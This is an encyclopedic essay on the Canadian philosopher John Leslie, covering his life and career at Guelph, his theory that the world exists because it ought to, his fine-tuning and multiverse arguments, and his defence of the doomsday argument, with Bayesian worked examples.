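# John Leslie: Philosopher of Existence and Human Extinction

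## Education, career at Guelph and honours

John Leslie, born in 1940, is a Canadian philosopher who taught for most of his working life at the University of Guelph in Ontario. Philosophers know him for three arguments. He holds that the world exists because its existence is good, and that no creator is needed to bring it about. He argues that the physical conditions for life are so delicate that they need explaining, and that the serious candidate explanations are God and a multitude of differing universes. He also argues that humanity runs a higher risk of early extinction than people suppose, partly because of our position in the order of human births.

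He had the idea about goodness before he had any training in philosophy, and most of the rest grew out of it.

### Oxford, advertising, Oxford again

Leslie gave the fullest account of his early life to the philosopher Kirk Lougheed in *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), published in *Religious Studies*. His parents were atheists. He first heard of God in sermons near his boarding school in Surrey, and decided he did not believe a priest who said unbelievers would suffer eternal loss. He has never felt enthusiasm for any faith since, though he has long believed in something he calls God. At eight, while reading Stevenson and Conan Doyle, he vowed to become a writer. He left school with a major open scholarship in English literature at Wadham College, Oxford.

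He studied psychology and philosophy there instead because of a popular book he had read before starting university, C.E.M. Joad's *Guide to Philosophy*. It introduced him to metaphysics, the study of the fundamental nature of the world, and he thought he might have an answer to its largest question, why anything exists. If a good world is better than nothing, he reasoned, perhaps the need for such a world is enough to explain its existence.

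This opinion was hard to defend at Oxford around 1960. Many philosophers there accepted the verification theory of meaning, which held that statements no observation could check are meaningless, and "metaphysics" became a term of abuse. Prescriptivism was also in fashion. Prescriptivists held that calling a thing good is giving a kind of instruction (make it, keep it), not reporting a fact. Since it makes no sense to order people to create the world, calling the world as a whole good seemed foolish. Leslie also met an objection that depended on neither theory. We explain a pot by pointing to a potter and some clay, which already exist, but when we ask about the totality of things, there is nothing left to point to. He compares the experience to having freezing water poured on his head.

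So he took his BA and left for the London office of McCann-Erickson, one of the city's two largest advertising agencies, where he wrote copy by day and meant to learn the writer's trade in the evenings. After a couple of years he found that what he most wanted to write about was why the world exists. By then he knew that the idea was not his alone. In his last undergraduate year he had read Plato out of curiosity, no examination requiring it, and found to his disgust that Plato seemed to have got there first, if obscurely. There was still the job of stating the theory clearly and working it out in detail. He wrote to Ian Crombie, his main tutor at Wadham, and with Crombie's help went back to Oxford to write a thesis on it. (Crombie also supplied the word "axiarchism" for the view that value rules the world. Reference works tend to credit the coinage to Leslie, who credits Crombie.)

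Leslie began teaching at Guelph before he had finished his graduate studies. After defending his thesis against further criticism for eighteen months, he received an MLitt, a research degree below the doctorate, which he thinks he probably needed to keep his job. In 1970 he published a ten-thousand-word summary of the thesis, "The Theory that the World Exists Because It Should", in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. The journal's editor, Nicholas Rescher, was already attracted to similar ideas, which Leslie counts among several strokes of "outrageous good luck".

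At least one online biography gives his degrees differently, as a BA in English literature in 1962 and an MLitt in classics in 1968. The subjects are almost certainly wrong. Leslie told Lougheed that he studied psychology and philosophy, and Closer To Truth's profile, *John Leslie*, lists a BA in those two subjects and an MLitt in philosophy. The profile may not be independent evidence, because Leslie edited a book with Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who created the television series, but Leslie's own account is good evidence of what he studied. The scholarship probably explains the mention of English literature, and someone could have mistaken a thesis defending a theory of Plato's for one in classics. The years seem right, since they fit with Leslie encountering Oxford philosophy as a student around 1960 and arriving in Canada as a lecturer in 1967 with his thesis unfinished.

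### Guelph and after

The University of Guelph's *Emeritus and former faculty of the Department of Philosophy* lists Leslie as teaching there from 1967 to 1996. The department was new and growing fast. Eleven of the philosophers on the list started in 1965 or 1966, and Leslie was one of five who started in 1967. At some point he chaired the doctoral programme that Guelph ran jointly with McMaster University.

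A sabbatical changed the direction of Leslie's work, coming just as cosmologists were beginning to see evidence of fine-tuning. This is the idea that life seems possible only if certain physical constants and starting conditions lie within narrow ranges. Leslie read about the subject in Oxford's Radcliffe Science Library and started writing articles. At the end of an early one, *Observership in Cosmology* (1983), he thanks Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council for a leave fellowship at Oxford, very likely for the same leave. The articles made his name in the philosophy of cosmology and led to Belgian-funded research at the Institute of Astrophysics in Liège, an unusual place for a philosopher of religion to work.

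The Australian philosopher J.J.C. Smart liked Leslie's ideas well enough to suggest that he apply for the research chair Smart was about to vacate in Canberra. Leslie did not get the chair, but he received what he calls the consolation prize of six months at the Australian National University, with airfares and housing paid. *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C.*, from the Lifeboat Foundation, also lists a visiting professorship in religious studies at the University of Calgary.

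When *Times Higher Education* published Leslie's *The end is nigh* in February 1996, it still described him as a professor at Guelph. He retired that year because, according to Counterbalance's *John Leslie*, he wanted to pursue his own research. The Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy, made him a Fellow in 1997, and in 1998 he toured Britain as the Exchange Lecturer sponsored jointly by that society and the British Academy. Guelph named him University Professor Emeritus. He later held an adjunct professorship at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. The Lifeboat Foundation and Aleo Review's *John Leslie on Cosmology* both record this post, but neither gives a date.

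Leslie kept publishing long into retirement, often still giving Guelph as his affiliation, as he did for "Infinity and the Problem of Evil" in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*. He also invented Hostage Chess, a cross between western chess and the Japanese game shogi.

### The books

Leslie usually tried out a subject in journals before he gave it a book. The philosopher Holmes Rolston III (1991), reviewing *Universes*, noted that nearly all its material had appeared before in widely scattered articles. The same goes for the book on extinction: Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *John Leslie*, has four articles on the doomsday argument between 1990 and 1994. In order of publication the books are:

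- *Value and Existence* (1979), the full defence of the theory in his thesis. Thinking about why a good world should exist led him to ask why this one suits living things.
- *Universes* (1989), which takes up that question through fine-tuning and weighs God against many universes.
- *Physical Cosmology and Philosophy* (1990), a companion anthology that he edited, with twenty-one readings, most of them already in print, and his own introduction to each.
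- *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). *Universes* had used the fact that observers find themselves only in certain universes, and here Leslie applied similar reasoning to when in human history they find themselves.
- *Modern Cosmology and Philosophy* (1998), an expanded version of the 1990 anthology. Some biographical notes print the title with its nouns reversed.
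- *Infinite Minds: A Philosophical Cosmology* (2001), a return to the theory of 1979, now with a much bolder account of what a world produced by value would contain.
- *Immortality Defended* (2007), which turns the same picture of reality on the question of life after death.
- *The Mystery of Existence: Why Is There Anything At All?* (2013), edited with Kuhn, which sets Leslie's answer among those of some fifty authors from Plato onwards.

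Leslie dates *Infinite Minds* to 2001. Philosophie.ch gives 2003, which is probably the year of the electronic edition. "What God Might Be" (2018) is a journal article, though some lists count it as a book.

### Bayes's rule

Leslie's reasoning about universes and about extinction depends on a rule for revising probabilities. He says informally in *The end is nigh* that hypotheses become more probable when they make sense of what we observe. The exact version is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds.

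The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability we give it before counting some particular piece of evidence. The odds on the hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out, is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

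The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a bag holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides. You draw a coin without looking at it, toss it three times and see three heads. Before the tosses, the odds that you held the two-headed coin were 1 to 9. A two-headed coin always gives three heads, while a fair coin does so one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds rise to 8 to 9, which means the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent.

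If the bag instead holds 999 fair coins and the one two-headed coin, three heads still give a likelihood ratio of 8. But the odds that you hold the two-headed coin rise only from 1:999 to 8:999, so the probability stays under one per cent. Strong evidence can leave a hypothesis very improbable if the hypothesis was improbable enough to begin with. A critic who rejects one of Leslie's conclusions may therefore be disputing the prior, the likelihood ratio, or both.

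### Observational selection and the anthropic principle

A telephone poll does not reach people without telephones. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* uses this example to introduce selection effects, the distortions that arise when our way of gathering evidence limits what we can find. Bayes's rule shows what goes wrong if we ignore them. Suppose everyone who answers the poll owns a telephone. That result was certain whether ninety per cent of the population own one or only ten per cent do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two possibilities stay the same.

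Observational selection is the same effect with existence in place of the telephone. Observers can find themselves only where and when observers can exist. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) recounts that the physicist Brandon Carter made this a rule for cosmology in 1973, in a talk at a celebration of Copernicus's 500th birthday. Under this rule, which Carter called the anthropic principle, the "conditions necessary for our presence as observers" limit what we should expect to see. His weak version concerns our location in time as well as space. For example, we should not be surprised to find the universe billions of years old, since stars needed a long time to make the heavy elements in our bodies. His strong version concerns the universe as a whole, which "must be such as to admit the creation of observers within it".

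That "must" has caused much confusion, which Leslie spends several pages clearing up in *Observership in Cosmology*. Carter meant only that the universe cannot have been bound to lack observers, given that we are here, and not that it was bound to produce them. The principle covers any intelligent observers, not just humans, despite its name, which Carter came to regret. Leslie also points out that the distinction between the weak and strong principles is partly verbal. If reality consists of vast regions, each too large for anyone near its middle to see the next, one writer will call the regions universes and another will call them places within a single universe.

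Three years later the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler published a different "strong anthropic principle", which allowed that a designer might have made the universe for observers, or that observers might somehow bring it into being. Many readers have since taken the phrase to mean this. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter objects that people have used his term for ideas that contradict his. Leslie sides with Carter in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Cosmology and Theology* (1998), noting that the principle as Carter stated it mentions neither fine-tuning nor God. Leslie also thinks the principle does not show that life-permitting conditions need no explanation, since it may still be surprising that any place is habitable, even though it is no surprise that we find ourselves in one that is.

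Leslie then goes beyond the restriction on where observers can be. In *The end is nigh* he imagines 100,000 technological civilisations, all of roughly the same size, arising over the lifetime of the universe. If everybody in them believed that their own civilisation was the earliest, only about one person in 100,000 would be right, so it would be rash to believe it of ours without good evidence. This does not follow from Carter's sentence about the conditions for our presence alone, which rules out places where no observer could be but leaves open how we should divide our expectations among the rest. Leslie's conclusion also requires the assumption that we should expect to be somewhere fairly ordinary, with each place weighted by how many observers it contains. Carter seems willing to add this assumption, since he describes the anthropic principle as a prescription for assigning prior probabilities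 and not merely as a reminder that some observations are impossible. Other philosophers are less willing, and much of the dispute over the doomsday argument concerns this assumption.

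## Why the world exists and why it permits life: "Value and Existence", "Universes" and later books

Leslie's theory is that the world exists because it should. He claims that the theory makes sense and that nobody can refute it by reasoning alone, but not that he can prove it. He concludes that people who want to know why there is anything at all should take it seriously, since most other answers fail. He makes this case at length in the 1970 article and *Value and Existence* (1979), and more briefly in *Efforts to Explain all Existence* (1978), a paper in the journal *Mind*.

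### How a need might create a world

Whatever explains why anything exists must be true even when nothing exists. An existing creator cannot be the explanation, because he is one of the things to be explained. Leslie thinks logic cannot explain it either. Logical truths are conditional, such as "if there are bachelors, they are unmarried." Truths of this form cannot explain why there are any bachelors, or why there is a universe or a God.

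Facts about possibilities remain. If nothing had existed, it would still have been true that a good universe could exist and that a round square could not. Leslie thinks it would also have been true that there was a need for the good universe. He asks us to imagine that scientists find a way to annihilate everything. Would the resulting blankness be in no way unfortunate? Anyone who thinks it would be a pity has accepted a need that holds with nobody there to feel it. The argument then runs:

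1. Some possible things are good in themselves, so that their existence would be better than nothing.
2. This would be true even if nothing existed. There would then be an ethical requirement for such things to exist.
3. An ethical requirement might be able to produce what it calls for, with no person or mechanism to act on it.
4. So the world may exist because its existence is good.

A need that holds in an empty world cannot be a duty, because there is nobody to have it. Leslie therefore separates ethical requirements from moral ones. A moral requirement is a duty to act, while an ethical requirement, in his sense, is just the fact that something's existence would be good. In the interview with Lougheed, he gives the example of a dinosaur's pleasure in basking in the sun, which was good even though nobody had a duty to provide it. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that God had a moral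 duty to create himself, but God's existence might still be ethically required.

Leslie grants that the meaning of "ethical requirement" does not include the power to create anything, but he suggests that some ethical requirements might still be creative. He compares them to bachelors, some of whom are poets even though being a bachelor does not make a man a poet. In his view, there would be no mechanism to discover. The need for a supremely good thing either is enough to account for that thing or is not, and every chain of explanations has to end somewhere.

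The word "might" in step 3 takes us from "nobody can rule this out" to "this may be the answer" only if we already think that existence needs an answer, and Leslie admits that intuitions differ on this. Most Greek thinkers were puzzled by change but found mere existence unremarkable, and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum was willing to suppose that the universe began without a cause. Leslie replies that we already trust induction, and prefer simple laws to complicated ones, without being able to prove that we are right to. Continuing to look for explanations seems to him no less reasonable. This is a good reason to look for an explanation of existence, but it does not show that there is one. Leslie himself concludes that it is "nowhere near obvious" that existence as a whole could have an explanation, and not quite obvious that it could not.

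The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing Jim Holt's *Why Does the World Exist?* for The New York Review of Books in 2012, called Leslie the most impressive of the Platonists Holt had interviewed. He added that Leslie understands his explanation to be "a poetic fantasy rather than a logical argument". This description undersells Leslie, who happily calls the theory speculative but defends it with Oxford-style arguments.

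### Axiarchism and extreme axiarchism

Axiarchism, the view that value rules the world, includes much of traditional religion. Someone who believes that a benevolent, all-powerful person simply exists, and created everything else, is an axiarchist. Leslie thinks most philosophers held some belief of this sort until well into the twentieth century.

In extreme axiarchism, Leslie's own version, things exist directly because their existence is ethically required, without a creator as intermediary. There may still be a divine person, but he too would owe his existence to its goodness, as the philosopher A.C. Ewing had suggested. Leslie is also content to call the creative requirement itself "God", which he believes was roughly the view of the theologian Paul Tillich. He now prefers to call his theory "Platonic creation" because so many readers missed the difference between axiarchism and extreme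 axiarchism.

### Mackie's objection

J.L. Mackie, one of the best-known atheist philosophers of his day, gave the theory a chapter of *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). In a verdict that Leslie quoted at length to Lougheed, Mackie called the theory "a formidable rival" to belief in a benevolent creator, and perhaps the better choice for anyone who demands an ultimate explanation. He found "no actual contradiction" in it, and agreed that, on the theory, a need would not require a mind to notice it and act on it.

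Mackie rejected the theory because he rejected objective value. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he had argued that when an action strikes us as simply required, the requirement comes entirely from social and institutional pressure that we have internalised. If he was right, an empty world would contain no requirements, and step 2 of the argument fails.

Leslie concedes that his own ethical beliefs come mainly from social pressure, but he denies that this makes value a fiction. Although Mackie found it odd that goodness should be invisible, eyes and electron microscopes can show us only what a thing is like, not whether such a thing ought to exist.

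Leslie then borrows a point from Mackie. Two identical cases cannot differ in value. If enjoying a piece by Mozart is good on Monday, the same enjoyment is good on Friday. So goodness is either necessarily present in all such cases or necessarily absent from them all. Leslie likewise holds that ethical needs either necessarily have creative power or necessarily lack it. In *Our place in the cosmos* (2000) he calls these necessities synthetic, meaning that they do not follow from the definitions of words. Since Mackie found no contradiction in creative value, he too has to believe in a synthetic necessity, one that makes value unreal or powerless.

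This exchange is roughly a draw. As Leslie himself says, the rule about Monday and Friday would hold even if nothing were ever good. Mackie also wanted to know what connects the goodness to the music, and calling the connection necessary does not explain it. But many philosophers believe in objective value, and Mackie's main objection gives them no reason to reject the theory. They still have to ask whether value can create anything, and the state of the world looks like evidence that it cannot.

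### Evil and the infinite minds

A starving child needs food, and the need does not produce any. If ethical requirements have power, why do so many of them fail?

In the 1978 paper Leslie answers, as many theologians do, that requirements conflict and stronger ones overrule weaker ones. A complex world of life and freedom may have to be one where crimes and natural disasters are possible. For instance, the need for people to decide things freely may outweigh the need for them not to start wars.

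In *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?*, Puccetti (1993) concedes that a lifeless universe would have been worse than ours, but objects that ours could certainly have been better. A universe much like ours but with one painful disease fewer seems both possible and preferable, and he asks why creative value would not have produced it. Puccetti also thinks the question of why there is something rather than nothing is flawed, because nobody could ever discover that there was nothing. This second objection is weak, and Leslie had replied to it fifteen years earlier. He argued that although nobody could truly report that nobody exists, it does not follow that somebody had to exist.

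Leslie's fullest answer to the complaint about a better universe is in *Infinite Minds* (2001), though he had sketched it in 1979. He gives up the assumption that our universe is all, or even much, of what value has created. He proposes that reality consists of infinitely many minds, each eternally contemplating everything worth contemplating, which gives it infinite value and makes it worth calling divine. This is a variant of Spinoza's view, in which there is only one such mind. Leslie reaches it by asking, in *Our place in the cosmos*, why anything except divine thinking would exist if value is creative. He answers that nothing else does, and that our universe, including its stars and people, is part of what a divine mind thinks.

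On this view, Puccetti's better universe also exists, as another object of the same thought. Our universe only has to be worth thinking about in addition to the others, even if it isn't the best.

Leslie's theory faces the problem of evil. If our world consists of thoughts, then a divine mind that thinks of a child's illness in full detail makes the illness real, though a mind with unlimited resources could presumably have thought only of better things. Leslie has to say that our world's good outweighs its harm, and that nobody could remove the harm and keep the good. It is also hard to see why our world is needed if a divine mind is already infinitely valuable, because on the ordinary arithmetic of infinite quantities, leaving out a finite world like ours would not make that mind less valuable. The theory's scale doesn't trouble Leslie, who told Lougheed that if value is creative, anything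 smaller would be "far too small". That may be right, but it is less helpful in explaining the child's illness than in explaining why there would be more than one divine mind.

The later works build on this picture. In *Immortality Defended* (2007), Leslie argues that people who are elements in the life of an eternal mind have reason to hope that death is not simply their end. *The Mystery of Existence* (2013), his anthology with Kuhn, presents the theory alongside its rivals. In the article "What God Might Be" (2018), he asks again what the word "God" should stand for if value is creative.

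### Fine-tuning

One chapter of *Value and Existence* is titled "Arguments from Life's Presence". A decade later, Leslie (1989) expanded the subject into a book, *Universes*. In it he calls the universe fine-tuned for life, without implying that anyone tuned it.

The speed at which the early universe expanded is a good example, and Leslie (1988) collects the figures in *The Prerequisites of Life in Our Universe*. Gravity would have pulled the universe back together if it had expanded too slowly, and matter would have thinned out before it could form galaxies if it had expanded too fast. The physicist Robert Dicke calculated in 1978 that if the speed one second after the Big Bang had been lower by one part in a million, the universe would have collapsed before it cooled below 10,000 degrees. If the speed had been higher by the same amount, stars could not have formed. The margin is narrower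 at earlier times, and Leslie cites an estimate of one part in 10<sup>55</sup>.

When Leslie wrote, physicists already had a possible explanation for the expansion speed. Inflation, a burst of accelerating expansion in the first instants, would have brought it very close to the required value. Leslie replies that inflation seems to need tuning of its own, because two contributions to the energy of empty space would have to cancel to better than one part in 10<sup>50</sup>. He expects some of his examples to be mistaken and relies on having a great many, which involve the strengths of the forces and the masses of the particles as well as the expansion. This is sensible as long as the examples are independent, but a single deeper theory might explain several at once.

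Leslie uses a story to argue that the constants would still need explaining even if such a theory showed that they could not have been different. Suppose we find the words MADE BY GOD in the crystals of granite all over the world, and a philosopher announces that the only possible laws of nature are ones that produce granite with those words in it. We would still want to know why the only possible laws were ones that produced that message.

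Another objection is that we cannot survey all possible universes to see how many permit life. Leslie replies that we need only consider universes with laws like ours but different numbers. If a bullet hits a lone fly in the middle of a large empty patch of wall, we suspect a marksman or a great many bullets, whether or not distant parts of the wall are thick with flies. This seems right as far as it goes, but we have a rough idea of where a stray bullet is likely to hit a wall, and we have no comparable knowledge about expansion speeds. Figures like one part in 10<sup>55</sup> therefore measure how narrow the target is, but not the probability of hitting it.

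### The firing squad

Some people think fine-tuning needs no explanation because, if the universe had not permitted life, we would not be here to wonder about it.

Leslie asks us to imagine facing a firing squad of fifty sharpshooters who all fire and miss. If they had not missed, we would not be considering the matter, but it would still be absurd to look for no further explanation. We should suspect that the sharpshooters wanted us to live, or that there are immensely many firing squads and we are among the rare survivors.

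Suppose, for illustration, that a sharpshooter who is trying to kill you misses one time in ten. If fifty of them fire independently, the chance that they all miss is one in 10<sup>50</sup>. If they had agreed to spare you, the chance that they all miss is close to one. By Bayes's rule, your survival therefore multiplies the odds that they had an agreement by about 10<sup>50</sup>. You could not have observed your own death, but that does not change either probability.

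A prisoner exists before the shots, whereas we did not exist before the universe, so Leslie tells another story. A mad scientist keeps a frozen, fertilised human ovum and will let it develop only if she catches a fish exactly 23.2576 inches long within ten seconds. A child is later told that he owes his life to this procedure, and that the scientist had one ovum and made one attempt. Leslie thinks the child should refuse to believe this, even if someone points out that he would not otherwise be around to ask.

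### God or many universes

Leslie finds two explanations that would make life-permitting conditions unsurprising.

One explanation for why the world permits life is that there are very many universes with different properties, combined with observational selection. Most of the universes are lifeless, so nobody sees them. Leslie stresses that the other universes have to be real. If your fishing tackle can hold only a fish of one exact length, and you catch one, the explanation may be that the lake is full of fish of different lengths. Merely possible fish would not explain the catch. Physics offers some ways to produce the variety among universes. As the early universe cooled, certain fields could have settled at different values in different regions, and these values affect the masses of particles and the strengths of forces.

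The other explanation is God. The God Leslie has in mind here acts through the choice of natural laws and initial conditions, not by designing particular organisms or interfering with nature from day to day. Leslie thinks God is most likely not a person but the ethical requirement that there be a good universe or universes, a requirement that is creatively effective. Its effects are those a benevolent person would choose, but it involves no deliberation.

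Leslie holds that fine-tuning does not favour God over many universes, or the reverse. If Bob's treasure chest is empty, and only Mike and Jim share the island with him, the empty chest is evidence against both of them. They may have stolen the treasure together, just as there may be a God who created many universes. What we believe will depend partly on our prior probabilities. A reader who agrees with Mackie about value will give Leslie's God a very low prior probability, and will therefore give more credence to the multiverse.

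### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that inferring the existence of many universes can rest on a mistake. A gambler walks into a casino, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the player must have been rolling for a long time. But earlier rolls do not make a double six any likelier on this roll. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy, and he accused people of committing it when they used fine-tuning to support an endless series of expanding and collapsing universes.

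Leslie and P.J. McGrath independently replied in *Mind* in 1988, objecting that Hacking had ignored observational selection. The gambler could have walked in on any roll, but we could not have observed a lifeless universe. Goff's *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* retells McGrath's example. Jane goes to sleep knowing that someone will wake her only if at least one of an unknown number of players rolls a double six. When she wakes, she may reasonably infer that there were several players.

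Roger White revived Hacking's charge in 2000 and extended it to every kind of multiverse. He thinks Jane's situation is unlike ours because any player's double six would have woken her, whereas a life-permitting universe somewhere else would have produced other people instead of us. In his view, we are more like a sleeper who wakes only if her one assigned player rolls a double six. If she wakes, she learns that her player rolled one, and the number of other players does not affect that roll.

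The disagreement is about what our evidence is. Suppose each universe has one chance in a million of permitting life. With a single universe, the probability that some universe permits life is one in a million. With a million universes it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent.

So if our evidence is that some universe permits life, it strongly supports there being many universes. But the probability that *this* universe permits life is one in a million whether there are many universes or only one, so the fact that this one does is no evidence for many. White says we must use the more specific evidence when we have it. If he feels sick this morning, then someone in the room feels sick, but his sickness is no reason to think that Adam got drunk last night.

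Leslie concedes in *Universes* that other universes could not have made ours any likelier to permit life, but he thinks they help anyway. If an arrow shot at random into a forest hits a Mr Brown, that is good evidence that the forest is full of people, although the others did nothing to raise Mr Brown's chances of being hit. This is surely correct for the archer, but it is less clear what Mr Brown should think. The arrow was just as unlikely to hit him whether or not he had company, and our position looks more like his than like the archer's.

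The story of the frozen ovum raises the same problem. Leslie thinks the child could believe the scientist if she said she had used millions of ova, trying once with each. Goff draws a different conclusion from a nearly identical case. Jane learns that a doctor having a breakdown rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she came from, and went ahead only because of a double six. Goff says she cannot infer that many other doctors did the same, since their dice had no effect on her doctor's. By that reasoning, Leslie's child was equally unlikely to be born in both of the scientist's stories, so his birth gives him no reason to prefer the one with millions of ova. Leslie would say that in the story with millions, somebody was likely to be born, and whoever it was would have asked the question.

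Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, sides with Leslie. He argues that the evidence still supports many universes once we consider the procedure by which a universe is selected for observation. Others reply to White's argument by denying that our universe could have had different constants. On their view, a universe with other constants would have been a different universe, so what needs explaining is only that a universe with these constants exists, and more universes make that likelier. Leslie cannot easily give this reply, because in *Universes* he supposes that the forces in our universe separated at random and might have separated in a way that ruled out life.

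If Hacking is right, Leslie's two explanations, many universes and God, are no longer evenly balanced. Supporters of many universes would need evidence from elsewhere in physics. The God explanation would be unaffected, because creative value, if it exists, would make it more likely that this particular universe permits life.

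## The doomsday argument in "The End of the World"

If humanity lasts for a very long time, people alive today will have been among the earliest humans, whereas if it ends soon, their position in human history will have been fairly typical. Supporters of the doomsday argument conclude that an early end is more probable than the ordinary evidence suggests.

Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. The physicist Frank Tipler passed it on to Leslie, who told Lougheed that his first reaction was "What nonsense!" Tipler persuaded him that this reaction was not obviously correct. Leslie then had to reconstruct the argument "only from rumours about how Carter was running it", a phrase quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* In *The Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom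 (2002) credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. Leslie later defended the argument in over a dozen papers and in *The End of the World* (1996). In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version he had found independently, which ignored prior probabilities.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an urn holds either ten balls or a hundred, numbered from 1 upwards, and you draw ball number 3. You are ten times as likely to draw that ball from an urn of ten as from an urn of a hundred, so by Bayes's rule the draw multiplies the odds on ten balls by ten. Leslie thinks your place in the order of human births works like the number on the ball. About 60 billion people had been born by the end of the twentieth century, and being born around that point is much less surprising if 200 billion people will ever live than if 200 trillion will.

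In a 1996 article for *Times Higher Education*, Leslie writes that, because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now. If the human race died out soon, living when we do would therefore be quite ordinary. But if it survived for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we do, and if it colonised the galaxy, fewer than one in ten million.

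Taking the figure of one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is

1/10 ÷ 1/10,000 = 1,000.

Leslie's first estimate of Doom Soon, based on dangers such as nuclear war and disease, was a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98 per cent. Bostrom gets the same answer from the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion.

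With a prior of one in a million, the same evidence would raise the probability only to about one in a thousand. The calculation also leaves out every possibility between a quick end and an enormous future. Bostrom points out that even a very long future would not make us unusually early if the population fell far enough.

### Five, thirty and forty per cent

Leslie did not believe the 98 per cent figure. He says in the article that the doomsday argument raised his own estimate from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. In odds, that is a move from 1:19 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13 instead of 1,000.

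The book, which came out a month later, is slightly more hopeful. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, quotes Leslie's estimate that the chance of surviving the next five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". This is the source of the often-cited 30 per cent risk, but "perhaps as high as" allows for a greater risk, so citing 30 per cent as Leslie's exact estimate is more definite than he was. If he again started from 5 per cent, the implied ratio is about 8.

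Leslie is probably restrained because he thinks the argument is weaker if the future is not yet determined. When you draw ball number 3, you learn something about the urn because its contents are already settled. If someone will toss a coin afterwards to decide whether to add another ninety balls, your draw is no evidence about how the coin will land. Similarly, if nothing yet settles whether humanity will destroy itself, our birth rank cannot be evidence about a fact that does not exist. In the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie calls the world "probably indeterministic" and says that this weakens the argument but leaves it with some force. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he went further and allowed that the argument might give no strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is indeterministic. But he defended the argument again in *The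 risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010).

The restriction lets Leslie avoid some embarrassing results. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines a gambler about to throw fair dice, who will pay for space colonies if she wins. If she wins, everyone alive today will have been extraordinarily early in human history, so doomsday reasoning seems to imply that she will probably lose. Leslie can reply that this does not follow if the throw is undetermined. But it would still follow if the dice obey deterministic laws, and it is hard to believe that the gambler's chances depend on whether they do. Bostrom rejects the restriction and does not think indeterminism weakens the argument.

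*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* shows how to calculate a milder shift. It compares theories about the true chance that a species like ours dies out early, rather than comparing a short future with a long one. Suppose you give one chance in twelve to a theory that puts this chance at 50 per cent, and eleven in twelve to a theory that puts it at 1 per cent. Doom Soon is then about 5 per cent likely overall. Your early birth raises this to only about 8 per cent, because even on the more dangerous theory half of all such species have enormous futures, and nearly everybody is born late. You get the full jump to 98 per cent only if you think doom is already either certain or impossible. Some spread of opinion in between would yield 40 per cent, but Leslie's article contains no such calculation, and his figure is best read as a judgement.

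### Could we have been born later?

Bostrom reports in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that by 2002 he had met over a hundred objections to the argument, many of which contradicted one another. One common objection is that future people do not exist yet, so nobody alive now could have turned out to be one of them, and we should not be surprised that we aren't.

Leslie answers in the book with a thought experiment about emeralds. In one century, experimenters give an emerald to each of three people. Several centuries later, they give one to each of five thousand others. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are living in. You should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier one, there would be three winners and five thousand losers. It would be a mistake to treat the two centuries as equally good bets on the grounds that,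 if you are in the earlier one, the five thousand are not alive yet and you had no chance of being among them.

This answers the complaint well, since it shows that we can reason about our place in a series whose later members do not exist yet. It is less successful as a model of our own situation, because the person with the emerald knows how many people there are in each century and has to guess the date, while we know the date and have to guess how many people there will be.

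To connect the two cases, Leslie needs us to ask what we would have expected without knowing our birth rank. Bostrom tries to describe someone who has all our evidence about humanity's prospects except that rank. He imagines that there may be a million other intelligent species, so we have no idea of our rank among all observers. But we would still know that we were roughly the 60 billionth human, and could still refuse to treat that number as if it came from a random draw. Bostrom concludes that someone who does not already find the draw plausible has been given no compelling reason to accept it.

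### The self-indication assumption

Other critics accept treating birth rank as random, but say Leslie overlooks that you may have been more likely to be born into a long-lasting human race, because it would contain more people. This is the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Olum credits the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) showed that it cancels the doomsday argument exactly. In the example above, the longer future contains 1,000 times as many people, so your existence lowers the odds of Doom Soon from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Your early birth then multiplies those odds by 1,000, which returns the probability of Doom Soon to 5 per cent.

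Leslie had already considered and rejected this objection. In a passage quoted by Kopf and colleagues, he says it is wrong "to treat ourselves as if we were once immaterial souls" hoping for bodies, with a better chance the more bodies there would be. *Doomsday* (2019) quotes a similar reply from the book, in which Leslie argues that if only ten people are ever born, none of them should be especially surprised to be one of the ten, because the unborn never find themselves to be anything.

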